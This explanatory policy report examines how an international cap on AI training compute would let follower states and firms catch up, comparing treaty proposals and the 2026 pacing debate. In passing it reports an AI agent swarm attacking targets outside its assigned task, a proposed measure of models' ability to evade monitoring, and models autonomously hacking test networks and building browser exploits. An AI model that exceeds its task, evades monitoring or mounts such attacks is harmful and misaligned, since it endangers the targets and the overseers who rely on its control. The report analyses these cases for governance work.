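# Catch-up and the spread of frontier AI under an international training-compute cap

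## What a training-compute cap is and why catching up becomes a problem

A training-compute cap is a limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Under an international cap, states would adopt the same limit and check one another's compliance. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such caps to keep developers from building AI systems that nobody can control. A cap stops the leading developers at the limit, but those further back can keep training larger models until they reach it too. The number of states and companies with the most powerful models allowed may therefore keep growing for as long as the cap lasts.

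### Training, weights, inference and FLOP

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is noise at first. During training, a computer gives the network an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word missing, measures how far the network's prediction is from the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of these steps, the weights hold what the model has learned. Developers then usually add post-training, a further round of training on chosen tasks that makes the model more useful and better behaved.

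Inference is running the finished model to get answers. The computer processes a question using the weights, which stay fixed, and produces an answer. This costs a tiny fraction of what training did. The weights are a large file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without paying to train it. A developer can therefore acquire a powerful model by stealing or downloading one, as well as by building it.

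Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication on a computer chip. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. If 10,000 AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of full speed for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 100,000 of these chips, the same training run would take ten days, and with 1,000 it would take nearly three years.

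### What a cap forbids, and why it counts computation

The limit applies to each model separately. A developer that keeps to it may still train more models of the same size, serve any number of customers, buy more chips and look for better algorithms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI development by international agreement. Four of them set a hard limit on training, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Three of the four add a lower threshold, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring. Two also restrict how fast a computing cluster may run, which would slow a forbidden run and give inspectors time to notice it. One sets a separate limit for post-training, because a developer could otherwise keep improving a lawful model.

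A training-compute cap is meant to limit dangerous capability. Nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists, so the cap limits one of the inputs instead. A model's capability depends mainly on its data, its algorithms and the computation used to train it. People can easily copy and hide data and algorithms, but computation requires physical chips, which few companies can make. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need; and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors monitoring these firms could count new chips as they left the factory and track them to the buildings where they run.

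Chips already in use are harder to count, but the research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It did this without inspection powers, which suggests that an agency with such powers could do better.

Training compute is only a proxy for capability. As algorithms improve, the same number of FLOP can produce a more capable model, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the parties would have to lower the threshold over time to keep covering the same dangers. If the parties don't, the ceiling, meaning the strongest capability anyone can reach under the cap, gradually rises even with full compliance.

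### How a cap closes the gap

In an invented example of how a cap affects the order of developers, the leader's largest training run uses 100 units of computation, Follower A's uses 30 and Follower B's uses 10. Without a cap, each developer would double the size of its largest run every year. The table shows their positions with no cap and with a cap of 100 units that takes effect in year 0.

| Year | No cap: leader / A / B | Cap at 100: leader / A / B |
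|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 30 / 10 | 100 / 30 / 10 |
| 1 | 200 / 60 / 20 | 100 / 60 / 20 |
| 2 | 400 / 120 / 40 | 100 / 100 / 40 |
| 3 | 800 / 240 / 80 | 100 / 100 / 80 |
| 4 | 1,600 / 480 / 160 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

Without a cap, the leader stays ten times ahead of B forever. With the cap, A matches the leader in year 2 and B does in year 4. This narrowing of the gap is catch-up. It increases the number of separate actors with ceiling-level models from one to three, and that increase is spread.

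A and B pass 100 units in the same years in either column, so the cap is not what gives them their models. The cap stops the leader from advancing further. Nobody builds the 1,600-unit model, which may be the one that escapes control, but nobody has it for defence either when A and B acquire models that could do serious damage. The cap also means that governments have to decide whether to let the followers reach 100 units. In an open race B needs no one's permission, but a treaty with inspectors and a register of chips could stop B at 10.

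The steady doubling is also a simplification, so the example shows only that followers would gain on the leader, not how fast. A cap might slow them down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed their progress, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from (that is, to train their own models on the outputs of) and worse algorithms and models to steal. On the other hand, a fixed level of computation is easier to reach than a rising one, and a leader that cannot use more chips for a bigger run may leave more of them for others to buy. Even after followers matched the leader's computation, a leader with better algorithms would still get a stronger model out of its 100 units.

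### The dilemma

Now suppose the three developers belong to three different states, which are negotiating the cap. The states have to decide whether A and B may go on to 100.

If the treaty holds A and B where they are, it gives permanent legal protection to a lead that happened to exist at signing. The excluded states would give up any chance of catching up in a technology that many governments regard as decisive for wealth and security, and would have to rely on the leader's good behaviour. They may well refuse to sign, which would be a serious problem for this kind of treaty because a single state outside it with enough chips could train past the cap while everyone else stayed under it. The treaty also could not fully keep frontier AI from the excluded states, because model weights can leak.

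If the treaty lets A and B rise, it is fairer and easier to accept, but more actors will hold dangerous models. Each new holder decides for itself whom to serve, how thoroughly to test, how well to guard its weights and whether to keep obeying the treaty. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards, and that this matters enormously when a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI. If so, each added developer's safeguards also have to hold. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that enforcement grows more expensive as more actors become able to breach an agreement. They are discussing a falling threshold, but catch-up also increases the number of such actors.

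There are three broad answers. Open entry allows any developer that meets set conditions to train up to the ceiling, and relies on those conditions to contain the danger. A licence limit fixes the number of developers who may train at or near the ceiling, even if others would qualify. A low ceiling sets the cap low enough that a model trained at that level could do little harm, whoever had it, so its spread would no longer matter.

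Requiring licences does not by itself limit how many are issued. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include licences for developers or users, but a licence can be available to anyone who passes a test, as a driving licence is.

### The calls to pace frontier AI in 2026

No training-compute cap is in force as of early December 2026, but there have been several appeals this year to slow AI down, many of them from the people who build it. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.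 They did not ask for a stop or a pause. Their premise was that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace development, as quoted in Fortune (2026). A working system for verifying a compute cap would be one of those tools. The appeal to government reflected a collective action problem. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single lab could risk slowing down alone.

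Pacing is a looser idea than a cap. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, take it to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Their options for the United States include a temporary pause on improving frontier models, minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for published safety work, and a rule that companies may use only older models to automate their research. None of these measures is based on the FLOP used in a single training run. Their plan for an international agreement appears separately, in *AI 2040*.

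On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published a plan of his own in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was alarmed that AI had, since about the summer, been speeding up the construction of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to its assigned task in an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the general direction within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

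The dispute that followed was largely about catch-up. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, objected that slowing down only lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up, and Leavy (2026) made the same objection in the title *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei had already conceded part of this in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, where he wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as American companies' lead over China allows, because beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

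That arithmetic applies when only one side slows down. If a cap binds both sides and both comply, the follower can catch up with the leader but cannot overtake it. The argument would then depend on whether parity is itself dangerous and how far each side could trust the other to stay under the cap.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China carries on, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, how large the lead would be, how long it would last, and how a marginal advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. These are fair questions for anyone who would stop followers from reaching the cap, because a permanent privilege needs a stronger justification than a vague fear of falling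 behind.

Beijing's response suggests how an excluded state might react. Amodei's September essay also urged Washington to withhold advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the Chinese commerce ministry took this as fresh evidence that America was seeking "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei admitted the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Both were reacting to export controls and one executive's essay, and no government had offered China a treaty. Still, any state that a cap would hold in second place could be expected to make the same complaint.

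Government policy has changed less than the companies' rhetoric. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel does not restrict anyone's training. A few days later, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) described the accord as voluntary.

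In a second round of appeals on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each one. This is closer to a ceiling than anything else the company leaders have suggested, though it would apply to capability and would rise as companies proved their safeguards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) discusses the proposal alongside Amodei's new outline for legislation, which includes independent audits, government power to block training, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules whose fixed costs large companies can absorb and small ones cannot. Followers abroad raise the international version of this objection. Eleven weeks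 after the September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

In the November essay, Amodei rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He repeated that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". The United States would thus be asking China to cooperate on safety while denying it the chips it needs to catch up.

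## How the height of the ceiling decides whether spread is dangerous

The danger of A and B reaching the ceiling depends on what a ceiling-level model can do. If the strongest lawful model can translate, draft contracts and write ordinary software, but gives no real help to anyone planning a disaster, it hardly matters whether three developers have such a model or three hundred. But if the model can break into a well-protected company network, every new holder adds to the danger.

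The expected harm from ceiling-level models is roughly N × h, where N is the number of holders and h is the expected harm from each. Catch-up raises N, while h depends largely on the height of the ceiling. If h is zero, the total stays at zero however many developers catch up. At the other extreme, if a single ceiling-level model could escape human control and disempower everyone, the cap has failed at its main purpose even with only one holder. The number of holders matters most between these extremes, where the world could probably survive one or two reckless holders but perhaps not thirty.

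To count as harmless, a ceiling-level model must stay harmless even after its owner has removed its refusals, trained it further on the dangerous task and given it the tools and computing power of a state. The safeguards that today's developers build into their models cannot count towards this standard, because the next holder may leave them out. Harm also depends on how well the rest of the world can defend itself and on what people can already get elsewhere. Another developer adds little danger, for example, if an equally capable model is free to download. A harmless model could still give its holder a head start on breaking the treaty, which is a separate danger.

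### The proposed limits

Existing proposals set very different ceilings. The lowest hard limit in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison is 10²⁴ FLOP, from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) both set it at 10²⁷ FLOP.

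The last column of the table shows how long it would take to reach each hard limit with the earlier example's cluster of 10,000 AI chips, each about as fast as Nvidia's H100.

| Proposal | Hard limit on training (FLOP) | Lower threshold (FLOP) | Limits on cluster speed | Time to hard limit on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴, and 10²³ for post-training | 10²², approval and monitoring | Monitoring above 16 H100s | 3 days |
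| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵, licence | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, licence above 10¹⁷ | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵, licence | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP a second, licence above 10¹⁸ | 8 years |

The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. The two proposals at 10²⁷ also differ in the cluster speed they allow. The largest cluster allowed under *A Narrow Path* is about the size of the one in the table and could perform only about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Its practical ceiling is therefore closer to 10²⁶, unless developers may join several clusters for one run. Aguirre allows a cluster ten times as fast, which could reach 10²⁷ in under ten months.

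Both proposals require a licence for any run between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. If models in that range are dangerous, the hard limit doesn't help, and safety depends on what the licence requires and who can get one.

### MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP

The MIRI draft comes closest to making spread harmless by keeping the ceiling low. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the level at which they expected danger with the algorithms of 2025. The limit was slightly below the compute used to train the strongest models with published figures at the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its V3 model, and OpenAI had used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download.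 A limit below what states already have is unusual, but the draft cites a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

Under the draft, anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without asking permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report its plans beforehand and let the treaty's technical body examine all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body can demand copies of the model during training or order a pause. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal unless the technical body grants an exception, which it may do for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

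The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hobbyist could hardly break the ban by accident, and someone trying to break it with unmonitored chips would need a long time.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could stop people from using large amounts of computation to make them much stronger, which is the purpose of the 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training.

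To stay safe, a ceiling would have to fall as algorithms improved, but Scher and colleagues would rather stop the improvement. Their draft treaty restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The treaty body would decide which of this research could continue under monitoring and which would be illegal, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the illegal research. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They expect the restrictions to affect fairly few people, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute.

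Much of today's AI industry would survive. Companies could still own their chips and run existing models for customers. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks could continue as long as it did not advance general capabilities. Factories could keep making AI chips, though the treaty body could limit annual production. Only treaty members could buy the chips, which gives other states a reason to join.

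The drawbacks are still large, and Scher and colleagues list several of them. The world would forgo benefits from more capable AI, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could leak commercial and military secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments could abuse their powers to monitor computing and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept all this because they think racing towards superintelligence is worse, and they expect an unrestricted race to concentrate power even more. A reader who puts the chance of extinction far below the 10% they use as an illustration could reasonably find the drawbacks too great.

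The draft nearly resolves the dilemma of catch-up for new models. Any member may train up to 10²⁴ FLOP with approval, whether or not it was a leader when the treaty began, and if models at that level are harmless, there is no safety reason to limit how many members train them. The political arrangements are less equal. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the treaty's governing council, each with a veto, and their inspectors could block any other country's training run above 10²² FLOP.

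Old models are a harder problem. The draft lets their owners keep running them but bars latecomers from training anything as strong, so a ban set below the current frontier would preserve the leaders' advantage for as long as the old models remained useful. The excluded states would have the same complaint as under a treaty that held only followers in place, although the leaders could not build anything better either.

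### What each limit would allow today

Until recently, outsiders had to guess how much compute the leading models of 2026 had used. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people often overestimate it. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These figures include post-training, as backslashN notes in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

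A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore let any developer with a licence train models of this strength, using at least ten times the computation needed, so a latecomer could succeed without matching Anthropic's efficiency. The few Claude models that may have used more computation would probably be lawful too. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the company's next and larger model will need about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If these outside guesses are right, a cap of 10²⁷ would block Anthropic's next model while still letting other developers catch up with its present ones.

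Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the answer is less certain. Anthropic's disclosure gives only an upper bound, so some of this year's Claude models could have been trained with less than 10²⁵. Nesov estimates that even with the more efficient methods of 2026, a developer would need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5.0, ten times the cap. A cap of 10²⁴ is below what DeepSeek used in 2024 and would almost certainly rule out new general-purpose models as strong as today's best.

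There is now direct evidence that today's best models are dangerous enough at hacking for their spread to matter. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. Its hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than earlier versions and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

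GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computation. The article also cautions that no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards. The head start weakens the result, and so does the lack of defenders, since a real company might notice an intruder and respond. Switching off the safeguards doesn't weaken the result as evidence about spread, because a new developer decides for itself whether its model has any.

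Tests by the security company Irregular show more of a limit. In one set of challenges, a model has to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and execute new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met this threshold.

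These results show that Astra-level models are dangerous enough for the number of holders to matter, though they don't prove that a hostile group with such a model could bring down a power grid. They also don't establish how much computation it takes to beat Zero Energy, because the network test was of OpenAI's models and the figure of 10²⁶ FLOP is for Anthropic's. Still, it would be surprising if OpenAI had needed more than ten times as much as Anthropic. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP therefore very likely allows models that can attack networks at this level. If the cap also left entry open, any well-funded developer could lawfully acquire a capability that few developers have today.

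backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion, that the disclosure is bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on monitoring computation, because a dangerous model may need less of it than their designers assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require. A low ceiling has its own price here, because smaller training runs need fewer chips and are easier to hide. The cluster in the table would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP over a long weekend.

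The Zero Energy result is also a problem for the MIRI draft, which Scher and colleagues designed for a world in which existing models were safe to run. They warned that once someone has trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm just by running, a treaty has to control inference as well as training. That would require much more intrusive monitoring. Today's models may not have reached that point, but they are closer to it than those of 2025, and the strongest are unreleased. Charts that Anthropic published on 4 December include three unreleased models from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November one is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP took effect tomorrow, all of these would count as existing models. Anyone who stole a copy could still run it, even though nobody could lawfully train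 another.

Better defences could make a given ceiling safer. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A cap could give them time to do so. In the earlier example, Follower B reaches the ceiling four years after the leader stops there. During those years, defenders could use the leader's model to find and repair the flaws that B's model could later exploit. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will be enough. They grant that people may eventually secure all critical computer systems, but they expect attackers to have an advantage in the meantime. They also suggest that some threats, possibly including biological weapons, may always be too hard to defend against. If they are right, some years of repairs could make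 a ceiling low enough to protect against hacking, but it could still be too high to protect against biological weapons.

### Limiting capability instead of computation

A limit on capability would avoid some of these difficulties. If states could agree on how capable a model may be, they would not have to guess how many FLOP it takes to reach that level, or lower the limit each time algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues would have preferred such a limit, but it requires a way to judge how capable a model will be before anyone trains it.

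On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that might partly fill this gap. It is called perplexity, and it describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage of training that comes before post-training. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If p₁, p₂, … , p_T are the probabilities it gave to the T pieces that actually came next, then

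loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten options. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

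Unlike a count of FLOP, loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as more computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who thought loss a much better basis than computation alone for this reason. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, also welcomes the measure but notes that the scores depend on how a developer divides text into pieces and on what data it uses, so they are hard to compare between companies. They would be even harder to compare between states that distrust each other.

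Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit. His main objection is that loss misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1, which had far more of this practice, scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, so a treaty with open entry would have let every latecomer build o3, the more capable model, while banning GPT-4.5.

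Mowshowitz observes that, by OpenAI's own figures, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time. A cap that counts compute from every stage of training, as the MIRI draft does, would cover the training compute behind those improvements even though loss doesn't reflect them.

Kaplan also argues that a company could easily cheat by adjusting its training to make the measured loss worse without making the model worse. He worries, too, that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

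He would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would give a fuller picture, but testers can measure them only once a model exists. If there were only a few leading developers, inspectors might test each new model before its developer used it for anything else. But every latecomer near the limit would need the same tests, and a developer whose model failed would already have the weights.

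## How followers reach the ceiling, and how many would

Followers can reach the ceiling in six ways: they can train a model themselves, pool resources with other states, use published research to train more efficiently, distil a stronger model, download one whose weights are public, or steal one. A per-run cap does not rule out any of them. Downloading and theft involve no training, and the other four routes comply with the cap as long as each training run stays below the limit.

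### Training alone or together

A developer that trains its own model needs chips, electricity, data, skilled staff and money, but it can rent the chips. Even Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used for other work, such as social media recommendations, but its owners could rent some of it to a newcomer.

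States that can't afford a leading training run could share the cost. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes this for "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent and computing but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Training a model costs the same however many countries share the result, although the cost of running it grows with the number of users. The blueprint would have members pool computing, researchers and specialist data in a few core facilities. Abecassis and colleagues think the alternatives are worse because countries that buy access to American or Chinese models depend on suppliers who can cut them off, open models lag behind the best, and separate national projects duplicate one another's spending.

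According to the blueprint, in October 2025 the United States had computing clusters equivalent to about 1,079,000 H100s, China had 231,000 and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. Running at 40% of full speed, the other G7 countries' combined clusters would perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps, in about a year. The European Union also plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and a single one could do the same work in under ten months.

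Abecassis and colleagues, who were not planning for a cap, expected the cost of a leading run to rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, so a partnership would have to keep spending more to keep up. Under a cap, the partnership would need to reach the ceiling only once. It would still depend on chips from American companies, and Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that slow consensus has hampered some earlier multinational projects. Money and chips may also not be enough. Meta had both and appears to have struggled partly because it had too few leading researchers.

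How many holders a partnership adds depends on who keeps the weights, which the blueprint leaves to the founding members. A partnership of ten members adds one holder if a central body runs the model for everyone, and ten if each member takes a copy. It could even limit entry if its members gave up their national projects.

A single state can pool resources too. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese developer can nearly match American developers in training.

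Published research makes each of these runs cheaper. A cap on training runs doesn't restrict access to that research, but a follower needs staff who can apply the new methods and enough chips to test them. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic attributed much of the recent improvement in models to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In the discussion under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 make pretraining compute about three times as effective. But developers keep many of their best methods secret, and would probably continue to unless the treaty made them share their research.

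### Copying a model

Distillation requires access to a stronger model's outputs, which a paying customer may have, and chips to train on them. The follower's training run counts towards the cap, but it can be much smaller than the run that produced the original model, so the cap hardly constrains it. Anthropic says distillation and the evasion of export controls have let Chinese developers stay close behind American ones. Anthropic competes with those developers and has an interest in tighter rules, but distillation does help followers keep up. It matters more under a cap, because a leader that has stopped at the ceiling can't pull away from followers that are learning from its model.

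Anyone who downloads open weights needs only enough computing power to run the model. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open model in cybersecurity in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

That is already good enough for serious attacks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they repaired, and built web pages that exploited those flaws. A page could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The model did this for six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. The researchers worked offline in a test environment,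 and they could not repeat the result with Chrome.

If a developer publishes a ceiling-level model, anyone with suitable hardware could have a copy. A treaty could forbid publication, but that rule would be separate from the compute cap. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press for such restrictions anyway as open models become more dangerous.

Monitoring large training runs would not reveal the theft of a model. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, Forethought, 2026) argues that an American lead is illusory while rivals can erase it overnight by stealing weights, copying secret methods or distilling American models. It cites a 2024 RAND study for the view that the leading companies are not on track to protect their weights against a state and would probably need help to do so.

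### A rule for counting holders

The number of holders is

N = P + C,

where P is the number of actors able to pay for one training run at the ceiling, and C is the number of others who obtain a copy. A consortium that keeps one set of weights counts once.

Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and quotes Dario Amodei as saying that it cost "a few $10M's". If the cost was $36 million, a dollar bought 10¹⁸ FLOP. At this price, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $10 million and a run of 10²⁷ costs $1 billion. The price is rough, because Epoch AI inferred the FLOP from the model's test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

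Suppose five actors could spend $1 billion on a run, another 200 could spend at least $10 million but less than $1 billion, and one further actor steals a copy. N is then 5 + 1 = 6 with a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP and 205 + 1 = 206 with a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Lowering the ceiling therefore makes each model at the ceiling less harmful, but it also lets more actors afford one. In this example the number of holders rises about 34-fold, so the lower ceiling reduces total expected harm only if the expected harm from each holder falls by a larger factor. A ceiling that only makes models somewhat weaker may not achieve that.

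A newcomer may have to spend more than the price of a single run. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion lasts about nine days. Much of a developer's compute goes to serving customers and running experiments, including failed ones. A newcomer that had to repeat all the experiments would need far more than the price of the final run, but one that could copy known methods would need less. Hardware also gets cheaper, algorithms improve and skilled researchers move between countries, so P tends to rise over time even if budgets don't.

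### Forecasts of the number of models

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models developers would release above various levels of training compute. They begin with the world's total compute for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this share among models of different sizes as developers did between 2017 and 2023, when models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total. In most simulations, the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. The table gives the median of 1,000 simulations, with the 90% range in brackets. Each figure counts all models released up to that date.

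| Training compute | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, their ranges included the actual number every time, but they had fitted the method to data from those same years, which weakens this evidence. They also warn that their medians are probably too low, because their database covers only notable models, and that some of their assumptions rest on about six data points.

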